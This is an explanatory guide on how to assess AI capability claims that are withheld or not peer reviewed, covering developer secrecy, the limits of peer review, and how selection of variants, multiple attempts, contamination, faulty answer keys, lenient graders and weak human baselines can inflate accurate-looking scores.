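# How to judge AI capability results that are unpublished or not peer reviewed

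## What does an unpublished capability result claim, and why is it withheld?

A capability result is a finding about what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do, such as a test score, a mathematical problem it has solved or a measured speed-up of research work. Most of what the public knows about these capabilities comes from the companies that build the systems, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) points out. Those companies choose what to publish, and they withhold a result when they keep back the model, the method, the data or the finding itself. Outsiders usually cannot repeat the test, and in most cases no independent specialist has reviewed the work before the announcement.

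Researchers often compare AI systems using a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The score is informative only if the answers were not in the model's training data. Careful testers therefore use a held-out set, which is test material kept out of the training data and, ideally, out of the developer's hands. The model runs inside a harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and prompts and controls how often it can retry. Changing the harness can change the score even when the model stays the same.

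Developers report many scores in a system card, the document they publish on a model's capabilities and safety tests. Academic researchers more often post a preprint, a paper put online before or without peer review. In peer review, a journal or conference sends a manuscript to independent specialists, who criticise it and advise on whether to accept it. "Unpublished" and "not peer reviewed" are separate shortcomings. Anyone can inspect a preprint that comes with its code and data, even if no reviewer has approved it, while a developer may publish a precise score in a system card for a test that nobody outside the company has seen.

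### The four parts of a claim

A sentence such as "our new model solves 90% of expert problems" contains several assertions, and one can be true while another is false.

- Correctness: the output or the score is right. The proof holds, the program runs, the marks add up.
- Attribution: the named system produced the output, and not a member of staff or some other model.
- Conditions: the number of attempts, the cost, the tools and the human help were what the developer states or implies.
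- Generality: the result supports the headline.

In an invented example, a developer called Halden announces that its unreleased model Rook repaired 180 of 200 faulty programs and so "works at the level of a senior engineer". Halden publishes the repaired programs, and an outsider runs all 200 and finds that 180 work. If the outsider's checks are good, this shows only that the 180 repairs are correct, not that Rook works at the level of a senior engineer.

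The files would look the same if a Halden engineer had finished thirty of them by hand, or if an older model had written half. A trustworthy log of the session would show whether Rook wrote them all, but not whether the repairs work, since Rook could have written 200 useless ones in a logged session.

Test conditions can greatly change what a result means. Suppose Rook has a one in ten chance of repairing any given program on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance of 22 failures in a row is 0.9 to the power of 22, or about 10%. If Halden allows 22 tries at each program and keeps any repair that passes, the expected total is about 180 out of 200. A model that gets only one try at each program and succeeds nine times in ten has the same expected total. An employer would value the two models very differently, but nobody could use the published files to tell them apart.

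Even if Halden confirms that Rook wrote every line at the first try and without help, the evidence still doesn't fully support the headline. The 200 faults may all be ones where success is easy to check, or the repairs may have been in Rook's training data. A senior engineer also has to decide what is worth building, which repairing faults doesn't test.

The same gap appears in real figures, such as the amount of code written at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, considered what a rise in that amount implies for the speed of Anthropic's research. Research may speed up by less than the amount of code rises. If coding fills half of a researcher's working time and AI makes it ten times faster, the same work takes 55% as long, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Even if coding took no time at all, the speed-up could not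 exceed 2 times. How far this applies to Anthropic depends on how much AI also speeds up the other work, and Kwa notes that colleagues at METR disagree with his modelling.

### Five cases of withholding

Which parts of a claim an outsider can check depends on what the developer keeps back.

A developer may announce a result without offering any evidence. In September 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, told reporters on a press call that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the motion of fluids. Stan (2026) covered the announcement in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*. Until evidence appears, all four parts rest on the developer's word. The wording of the claim may also change once there is evidence. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* judged that the published material narrowed the claim.

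In another case, the developer publishes the output but keeps the model secret. OpenAI did this when it released the proof, which its *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) attributes to an internal model that the public cannot use. Mathematicians can check whether the proof is correct, but they still depend largely on OpenAI's account to know whether the model produced it and under what conditions.

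A score from a private test is harder to judge because the reader cannot inspect the tasks or the answers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) describes a public risk report by Anthropic that relied substantially on in-house test suites and a staff survey, and gave only summaries of the results. Keeping a test private has a legitimate purpose, since a secret test is less likely to leak into training data. A private score may therefore be more accurate than a score on a well-known public benchmark, but a reader who has only the score cannot check its accuracy.

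Some developers redact a report, removing material before publication, or ask an outside reviewer to make the redactions. The effect depends on what is removed. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies, the reviewers said that the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. Anthropic's redactions to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) removed most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative, so readers of that report have to rely much more on METR's judgement.

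Finally, a developer may never announce a result. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. The internal version can differ from anything on sale. For example, companies often give their researchers "helpful-only" models, designed to comply with any request. Outsiders may learn of unreleased systems years afterwards, or by accident. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that METR's assessment identified a 2022 Anthropic model by the codename "Unreleased 2022". AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) reports that in July 2025 a US government staff member accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models belonging to xAI, the developer of Grok.

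*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates secret internal systems as harder to monitor than released ones, and lists spies, unintentional leaks, whistleblowers and interviews among the possible sources of information about the secret ones. These sources may reveal that a model exists but not what it can do. If nothing leaks, outsiders have no claim to examine and can't estimate how out of date their knowledge of the most advanced systems is.

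### Why developers withhold results

Competition is the reason for withholding that people in the field mention most. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer on whether AI companies would release models that can do AI research, half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected public release. The danger of helping competitors came up in 12 interviews. Limited computing power came up in 10, since hardware that serves customers cannot run a company's own experiments at the same time, and security came up in 6. Field and colleagues had invited 182 people, so the counts help show how some insiders reason but are a poor measure of how common each view is.

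Those answers concern models, but a result alone can also reveal information a company wants to keep private. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, note that details about a model's family or how a company divides its computing power could reveal its research strategy, including a new training run long before release. News that a company has shifted much of its computing power to internal work might also push competitors to do the same.

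Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave both a commercial and a safety reason for his company's redactions. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, he called the material "commercially sensitive" and said that publishing it "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". An outsider can hardly test the safety reason, because a company with only commercial motives would redact much the same passages. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

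Publishing a result could also help people misuse the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says developers already hold back details of how someone might use a model to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and argues that many details relevant to safety and security are legitimately confidential. Describing a safeguard can also help an attacker get round it.

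Companies also withhold results because the work is unfinished. They commonly test and refine a model internally for months before releasing it, which AI Frontiers considers a good thing. A score from the middle of training may be obsolete within weeks, and a company that announces a mistaken result will find it hard to retract.

Outsiders often cannot tell which of these reasons applies. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi (2026) looked at an unreleased Anthropic model codenamed Model 2. It scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 54.8% for the earlier Mythos Preview. He could think of several good reasons for withholding Model 2: Anthropic might have specialised it for internal tasks, considered it too dangerous to release, or feared that it would speed up others.

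### Why outsiders need them

Governments cannot plan for capabilities they do not know about. Computer Weekly's *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* (2024) reports on an open letter that current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published in June 2024. The employees wrote that AI companies held "substantial non-public information" about the capabilities and limitations of their systems, with only weak obligations to share it with governments and none to share it with civil society. OpenAI replied that staff had ways to raise concerns, and that confidentiality kept the technology from malicious actors. A later law such as California's SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and submit quarterly summaries, but Charnock and colleagues note that it does not specify what information about internal deployments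 they should disclose.

Even released systems can improve without many people noticing. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) argued that the clearest advances of 2025 came in coding tools that most people, including journalists and policymakers, never use. It also argued that people cannot prepare for the pace of development if they are unable to see it.

Investors, insurers and business customers have money at stake, so they need to know whether a product does what its maker claims, but few can test it thoroughly. Brundage and colleagues describe a familiar market failure that can follow, in which a careless developer makes claims similar to a careful one's while spending less on precautions, and buyers cannot tell the difference.

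Scores on research and programming benchmarks can alert outsiders to a jump in what internal models can do. For safety, the scores are useful mainly if they come out before that jump has consequences. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published information about the safety tests, according to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*.

Scientists also want to know the method and the failures. The mathematician Terence Tao, whose remarks appear in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery*, complained that AI companies rarely disclose their models' failed approaches, although dead ends often lead to later discoveries. Secrecy causes a similar problem in safety research, where *On closed-door AI safety research* points to teams repeating work that others have already done in private.

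Charnock and colleagues propose a compromise in which developers publish summaries or redacted versions and give the sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties. Some information, such as a model's family, could become public after a short delay. This would address much of the worry about competitors, but the public would have to trust the people who see the full version. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) argues that private disclosure alone cannot create the trust and accountability that public disclosure can.

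The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because the facts readers most need are often not the ones competitors would most want. Brundage and colleagues find that public information rarely shows the precise conditions of a test, whether the conclusions generalise, or whether the company softened or left out negative findings. A training method is a plausible trade secret, but it is harder to see what a competitor would gain from learning that Halden allowed 22 attempts per program.

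### Interests in both directions

Readers tend to suspect developers of exaggerating, and developers do have reasons to. In interviews by Field and colleagues, participants mentioned a culture of boasting about capabilities, and one startup founder said the companies must manage investors' expectations because they need to raise "another $20 billion every year." An impressive result may also attract customers and recruits.

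A company can also benefit from understating its results. Charnock and colleagues note that a company that discloses how independently its models work may attract scrutiny from regulators and the public. Developers also set capability thresholds in their own safety policies, and a company may prefer to find that its models fall below them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also judged that the public report understated how fast development was accelerating. This doesn't prove that the understatement was intentional, since caution or uncertainty can also produce one.

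A reader who knows only that a developer has something to gain therefore can't tell whether to adjust its figures up or down. The interests can conflict even within one company. For example, when METR published its findings in November 2026, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its chief executive had recently called on the whole industry to slow down.

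## What does peer review check, and what does it miss?

Outsiders may not be able to tell which way a developer's interests have skewed a figure, so they would like someone with no stake in it to check it. In science, peer reviewers, also called referees, traditionally do this. The authors respond to the reviewers' criticisms and revise the manuscript before an editor decides whether to publish it. Machine-learning researchers mostly publish at conferences, where committees of reviewers do the same work on a fixed schedule.

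NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, received 9,122 submissions in 2021. More than 8,000 unpaid reviewers read them, and nearly every paper had at least three reviews (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*). Reviewers rated their own confidence on a five-point scale. The descriptions of the three lowest ratings, the third of which is "fairly confident", all include the sentence "Math/other details were not carefully checked".

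In a trial at the BMJ, a medical journal, peer reviewers spent just under two hours on each manuscript on average, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review of biomedical journals*. In that time a specialist can follow the argument, notice a missing comparison and ask for details. Reviewers rarely rerun the experiments or see the raw data, and they could hardly repeat an expensive training run. If Halden, the invented developer with 180 repaired programs, submitted a manuscript, a good reviewer would ask how many tries Rook had at each program, but would have to trust Halden's answer.

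### How far reviewers agree

In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS measured how much a paper's acceptance depends on who reviews it by sending about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. Beygelzimer and colleagues, who ran the 2021 experiment, give figures for both.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees reviewed | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
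| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

In 2021, each committee accepted about 22.7% of the papers, so two committees choosing at random at that rate would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1%, of them. The real committees disagreed on fewer, but rerunning the process would still have replaced about half of the accepted papers.

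Much of this disagreement had little to do with whether the papers were correct, because committees also judge novelty and importance. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) split each 2014 score into three parts: the paper's quality as agreed by its reviewers, the reviewer's general leniency, and the reviewer's individual opinion of that paper. With leniency removed, agreed quality had a variance of 1.28 and individual opinion 1.27, so individual opinion accounted for about half of the remaining variation. Higher scores went with more citations over the following seven years among the rejected papers, but not among the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but not strong ones, though citations measure a paper's influence rather than its truth.

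Some of the disagreements concerned correctness. After the 2021 conference, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed the senior reviewers what the other committee had written and received comments on 99 of the 203 disputed papers. In nearly half of the comments, the reviewer called the paper borderline. In other cases, one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof or a flawed method, that the other had missed.

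### How many errors reviewers find

Agreement is an indirect measure, since two committees can overlook the same mistake. Medical researchers have tested error-finding directly by adding mistakes to papers. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, randomly assigned 607 BMJ reviewers to one of two kinds of training or to none. During the study, they sent each reviewer the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method added.

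Before any training, the reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors. The averages were 2.71 on the second paper and 3.0 on the third, and training made only a slight difference. Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, a faulty procedure for assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection found it, but fewer than 40% of the others did. The reviewers knew that the papers were part of a study, which may have made them more or less careful than usual.

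A journal normally uses several reviewers, which helps. If three reviewers each had a 29% chance of finding any given error, and their chances were independent, they would find about 64% of the errors, or between five and six of the nine. The true figure is probably lower because some errors are hard for everyone to find. These errors were visible in the text, and a reviewer is even less likely to detect a failed run that the paper doesn't mention.

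Reviewers also miss omissions. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials.

Attempts to repeat published work give a rough idea of how much unreliable work passes peer review. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, review the two best-known projects. In psychology, researchers repeated 100 studies from three prestigious journals, and 36% gave a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original. In cancer biology, a team set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers but completed only 50. The effects in those 50 were on average 85% smaller than the papers reported. None of the cancer papers included a protocol detailed enough to follow. A failed repetition doesn't prove the original wrong, since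 the second team may have made the mistake, but peer review had clearly not ensured that others could repeat the work.

### DeepSeek-R1

Large language models are rarely peer reviewed. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a news report reprinted from Nature, describes R1 as probably the first major model to undergo peer review. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with a preprint, and Nature published the reviewed paper on 17 September. Anyone could download the model, so outsiders had been testing it for eight months by then. The referees mattered most in examining how DeepSeek had made R1, which outsiders could not learn from the model itself.

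DeepSeek trained R1 largely by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which the model earns a reward for each correct answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the reward rules, the number of answers sampled per question and the length of training. It also separates test conditions that a press release might not distinguish. On AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, a precursor called R1-Zero scored 77.9% on single attempts and 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of 16 answers.

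DeepSeek responded to the referees by clarifying technical details, including the kinds of data it had used, and adding information on safety. The supplementary material disclosed for the first time that training R1 cost $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the underlying model. The referees also got the company to describe the model in somewhat less human terms, though the revised paper still reports an "aha moment" during training.

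The referees could not settle where R1's ability came from. Press reports in January had said that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on the output of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from those models, but acknowledged that its base model had been trained on whatever AI-generated text was already on the web. DeepSeek did not publish the training data. One referee, Lewis Tunstall of the AI platform Hugging Face, told Nature's reporter that he could not be completely sure the denial was true. Replication attempts by other laboratories, which were not part of the review, persuaded him that DeepSeek's method was probably enough without copying.

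Another referee, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, praised DeepSeek, saying it "basically showed its hand". But in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers*, he said that a fixed benchmark cannot show whether a model reasons its way to an answer or remembers it. DeepSeek had filtered test questions out of its training data, but its researchers conceded that paraphrased versions could slip through. The referees therefore improved the account of the method but left open much of the question of what produced the model's performance and how widely the claim holds. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover of Nature?* describes a later published critique that again raised the contamination of the training data and the limited safety tests.

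### Google's chip-design paper

Because R1 was open, other laboratories could test what the referees could not. In an earlier Nature paper, published in June 2021, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google described a reinforcement-learning system that arranges the components of a computer chip. They reported that within six hours it produced layouts as good as or better than those of human engineers, and that Google had used it on its own AI chips. Outsiders could not repeat the central comparison because the designs of those chips were proprietary.

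Andrew Kahng, a chip-design specialist at the University of California, San Diego, wrote a favourable commentary for Nature when the paper appeared. He later led a team that rebuilt the method from the paper and Google's released code. In 2023 the team reported that older techniques generally did as well or better in its tests. The Google researchers replied that Kahng's team had not pre-trained the system on other chips, which they considered essential, and had given it far less computing power.

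Nature attached a warning to the paper in September 2023 and withdrew Kahng's commentary. A year later, after an investigation, it lifted the warning and published an addendum in which the Google researchers explained more of the method. They also released a pre-trained version of the system. Critics were not satisfied, and the two sides exchanged further papers in November 2024. At that point the paper had not been retracted, and specialists still disagreed about whether the system beats the best alternatives under fair conditions. The three-year argument was largely about pre-training and computing power, which the published paper had not specified well enough for others to reproduce.

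### The cost in time

Review also takes months. NeurIPS 2021 stopped taking submissions on 28 May and announced its decisions on 28 September. By the day the reviewed paper on R1 came out, users had downloaded the model 10.9 million times.

The academic literature on AI capabilities also lags for other reasons. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) used a language model to identify 18,574 papers and preprints, published from 2022 to early 2026, that evaluate named language models on practical tasks. For 12,668 of them, they could compare the model in the paper with the best one publicly available at the time of the test, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, and the gap was growing by about 4 points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released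 nine months apart, differ by 7.9 points.

That median is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers available in full stated when the test took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the dates. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. Authors who record dates may also choose models more carefully, so this smaller figure may not apply to the other papers. Both figures measure the gap on the day of the test, and writing, review and publication then add to it. Slow review therefore explains only part of the total gap, and the use of cheaper or older models also contributes.

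Gringras and Salahshoor point out that old results can still be true. The problem arises when a paper about one dated model makes claims about AI in general, which they estimate happens in about half of the abstracts. They also excluded papers that test only in-house or unreleased models. A reader who waits for the reviewed literature will usually learn about models that their developers have already surpassed, and very little about models that developers keep private.

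Peer review also doesn't reliably ensure that papers report their test conditions. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an audit of 159 medical papers on language models, all from highly ranked journals. About half included the exact prompt, and 6.3% stated whether the model had access to the web.

### What a substitute has to supply

Peer review does several jobs, and anyone who wants a substitute for it when a result is withheld has to ask which of those jobs the substitute does.

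- Error screening: specialists look for mistakes before others rely on the result. For some outputs there are stricter methods, such as a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof.
- Independence: the people who judge the work have no stake in it, the authors did not pick them, and they can recommend rejection. A consultant whom the developer chooses, pays and can forbid to publish offers much less.
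- Disclosure of method: referees can make publication depend on details that the authors left out. This is the main way in which review brings the conditions of a test into the open.
- A dated record: the journal fixes a version of the claim to which readers can hold the authors. For new submissions since 16 June 2025, Nature (2025) also publishes the referees' reports and the authors' replies with each paper it accepts. Under a format called registered reports, a journal reviews the plan of a study before the results exist, which fixes the record earlier still.
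- A route to correction: somebody other than the authors can attach a warning, require an addendum or retract the paper, as Nature's editors could in the chip-design dispute. A company that announces a result on its own website can change or delete the page without telling anyone.

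## How can an accurate number still mislead?

A correct number can still give a false impression, because it depends on which model the developer entered, how many tries it allowed, where the questions came from and who marked the answers. A referee can ask the developer about these details, but most readers see only the final number. The developer usually knows a fact that would correct the impression.

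### Picking the best of several variants

Near the end of development, a company often has several candidate versions of a model, each trained slightly differently. It can test them all and announce the best score. Every score depends partly on luck, because a test includes only a sample of the possible questions, and good luck probably raised the top score.

Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants of a model, each of which would correctly answer 60% of all possible questions of a certain kind. On a test of 500 questions, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in one score) is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points. If the ten errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the best of the ten scores will on average be 1.54 standard errors too high, or about 3.4 points. A developer that announces only the best score can expect to report about 63.4%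 for a model whose true rate is 60%.

Developers normally test every variant on the same 500 questions, so the errors are not independent. If the test happens to be easy, all ten scores rise together, which doesn't help any one variant stand out. If three quarters of the variance in the errors is shared, the gain from picking the winner falls by half, to about 1.7 points. Variants can also differ in real skill, so part of the winner's lead may be genuine.

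*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, then the best-known public ranking of language models. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings, and the gap between two ratings gives the chance that one model beats the other. Singh and colleagues tracked the unnamed models on the site from January to March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4. They counted 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and one from the startup Reka. Meta had another 16 on a separate ranking for image tasks. Companies did not have to publish the scores of the variants they dropped.

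To see how much ratings could differ by luck alone, the researchers entered two identical copies of a model without telling the organisers. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. On the usual rating scale, a lead of 17 points means winning about 52% of the votes. Each rating had a margin of error of roughly 20 points, so chance easily explains the gap. If those margins are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points. A company that entered 27 equally good variants with independent errors could then expect the best rating to be about 22 points too high.

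The organisers of Chatbot Arena disputed the paper, replying that they publish a score only for the model a company releases, and that the strongest of several different models deserves its higher rating. This is reasonable where the variants differ in skill, but a variant can also score highest by luck, and that advantage would fade only as new votes came in after the release. Several of the paper's researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the same ranking, and the paper acknowledges this.

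Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every score permanently and to limit each company to a few private variants at a time. On other tests, developers could disclose how many variants they tried and what each scored. Readers could then estimate how much choosing the best variant raised the published score. Without that list, they see only the favourable results, as doctors do when a drug's unfavourable trials go unpublished.

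Selective reporting can also make a model look weaker than it is. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, notes that some safety reports give results only for the version of the model with its safeguards on. Anyone who later got around the safeguards would have a more capable model than the one in the report.

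### Counting several attempts as one

A developer can also select among a single model's answers, as in the example where Halden allowed Rook 22 tries at each program. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so another try can succeed where the first failed. By the same arithmetic, a model that succeeds on 20% of tries has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in eight independent tries.

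Researchers call this measure pass@k, the share of questions on which at least one of k attempts is correct. The model in the example has a pass@1 of 20% and a pass@8 of 83%. An announcement could truthfully use either figure as the model's success rate.

The 83% also depends on the model having the same chance of solving every question. If it always solves a fifth of the questions and never solves the rest, extra tries don't help and its pass@8 is also 20%. A model that averages 20% on single tries could therefore have a pass@8 anywhere between 20% and 83%, so readers cannot work out one figure from the other.

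Pass@k is a fair measure when someone can easily recognise the correct attempt. A programmer with good tests can run eight programs and keep the one that works, but a patient with eight different diagnoses has no similarly easy way to pick the right one.

Majority voting avoids this difficulty. The developer collects several answers and submits the most common one, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero's higher score. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, the majority of nine independent answers will be correct 73% of the time. If it is right only 40% of the time, voting reduces the chance to 27%. Voting helps when the correct answer is the model's most common one. Users can do the same if they pay for nine answers instead of one.

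A developer that reports the single-attempt score beside the higher score from several attempts shows how much the extra attempts contributed. McCaslin and colleagues also ask for the number of runs and for both typical and best scores.

Public records often lack such details. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compiled about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the wording of the prompt. Some of these gaps may come from the databases the team used rather than from the original reports. Where more than one organisation had reported the same measure, the scores differed by more than the team's 5% threshold in about half of the cases. Readers can seldom make that comparison, because 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only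 one party.

### Questions the model has already seen

Developers train language models on text from the web, where many benchmarks are available, sometimes with their solutions. Researchers call it contamination when test material gets into the training data. Suppose 100 of a test's 500 questions were in the training data, and the model solves 95% of those but only 50% of unfamiliar ones. Its score is 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 50, or 59%. The score is accurate, but it overstates by nine points how well the model would do on a customer's new problems.

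Training on similar questions can also raise a score, even if none of the test questions has leaked. Companies with models on Chatbot Arena receive many of the prompts visitors type. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models whose weights anyone can download have together received 29.7%. Private testing also helps a company because entering more variants brings in more prompts to train on.

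The team also trained versions of a model on the same total amount of data, but varied how much of it came from the Arena. When the Arena share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a separate test that closely tracks the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Performance on other tasks improved little. This shows that a company could gain a good deal on this kind of test by training on Arena data, without a matching improvement elsewhere. It doesn't prove that any company did so.

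The most useful disclosure about contamination is the model's score on questions written after the developer finished collecting training data. If the score falls from 59% to 50% on new questions of equal difficulty, the model had probably memorised some of the old answers. Training on similar questions is harder to catch this way, because it would also raise the score on new questions of the same type. A tester would have to try a different type of task to detect it.

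### Faulty answer keys

Even when the questions are new to a model, its score can mislead if the answer key is wrong. SWE-bench Verified, for years one of the most quoted programming benchmarks, contains 500 real problems from open-source software. The model writes a fix for each problem, and a program runs tests to check it. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

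Faulty tests affect about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If a model repaired all 500 programs correctly but every faulty test rejected its repair, it would score 83.6%. In practice, faulty tests accept some solutions. For example, a test may require a function name that the problem never mentions, and a model can pass by guessing the name or remembering the original repair. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Near the top of the scale, a higher score could therefore reflect better memory rather than better programming.

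OpenAI had chosen the 138 problems because models struggled with them, so faults may be much rarer among the other 362. OpenAI still concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

Developers can deal with a faulty answer key by publishing a second score for only the questions that an independent audit found sound. If two models are three points apart on the full test but tie on those questions, the difference comes from the faulty questions.

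### Graders chosen by the developer

A program can test software, but an essay or a laboratory plan needs a judge, which is now often another language model. Developers that run their own tests also choose the judge and write its instructions.

Suppose that 60% of a model's answers are correct. A lenient judge accepts 98% of the correct answers and 15% of the wrong ones, which gives a score of 64.8%. A stricter judge accepts just as many of the correct answers but only 2% of the wrong ones, which lowers the score to 59.6%. Two developers could each truthfully report one of these scores for the same answers, and a ranking that mixed them would put one copy of the model about five points ahead of the other.

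Outside testers face the same problem. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, uses a rotating panel of leading models to grade GDPval-AA v2, a test of professional work. A panel reduces the influence of any one developer's model, though the judges may all favor, say, long and polished answers. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* also lists the number of tasks and the grading method for the tests in its index, details that many developers' announcements leave out.

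A description of the judge is less informative than evidence of how well it works. Independent specialists can mark a random sample of the same answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the developer can publish how often they agree with the judge. The developer should report this separately for correct and wrong answers. The lenient judge in the example above is right about 93% of the time, but that overall figure doesn't show that nearly all its mistakes favour the model.

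### Weak human baselines

Developers often explain a score by comparing it with human performance. McCaslin and colleagues note that reports sometimes describe a model as "above human average" without defining the comparison group. If five specialists score 80% on a test and fifteen people from outside the field score 30%, the group average is 42.5%. A model that scores 50% is above that average but 30 points behind the specialists.

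Human scores also depend on the test conditions. People who have ten minutes per question and no reward for accuracy will usually do worse than people working as they would in their jobs. Sometimes the people and the model take different versions of the test. When OpenAI tested its o3 model on ProtocolQA, a biology benchmark, it changed the multiple-choice questions to open-ended ones, which it considered harder and more realistic. Scores from people who had taken the original version would not have been a fair comparison, because a person who guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time.

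GDPval-AA v2 sets human performance at a rating of 1000. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 1818. Under the usual formula for such ratings, that gap implies that the judges would prefer the model's work to the human work about 99% of the time. The model may be that much better at these tasks, but the judges' taste or the conditions the people worked under could also explain some of the gap.

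To judge such a comparison, a reader needs to know how many people took part, how the tester recruited them, what qualifications they had and what conditions they worked under.

### Companies that rate their own work

Benchmarks have fixed questions, but a company that measures how much AI contributes to its own research also has to decide what counts as a piece of work and what counts as a contribution.

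In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL3 the AI collaborates, doing large parts of a task under close direction, while at AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt under a person's supervision. Anthropic put 26% of the work at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% at AL3 or above. It found no area of work at AL5.

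Anthropic's own models made these ratings from internal records, including Slack messages. The headline figure is sensitive to how they judged the difference between doing "large parts" of a task and doing "most" of it. If 90% of the work is at AL3 or above and 26% is at AL4, then 64% is at AL3. If slightly more generous ratings moved one in ten of those AL3 items up to AL4, the headline figure would rise from 26% to 32.4%. If the ratings were equally generous in February and August, and the records were of the same kind, the trend would be distorted less than the figure for either month. Written records may also miss what people work out in conversation, while AI agents tend to leave a full written record of their work.

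A reported share of work also needs to specify its unit, such as tasks or hours. An engineer might spend 30 hours of a week on one difficult problem and an hour on each of ten small jobs. If Claude leads five of the small jobs, it leads 45% of the tasks but only 12.5% of the hours. Neither figure measures how much faster the research goes, for the reasons Kwa gave about the amount of code.

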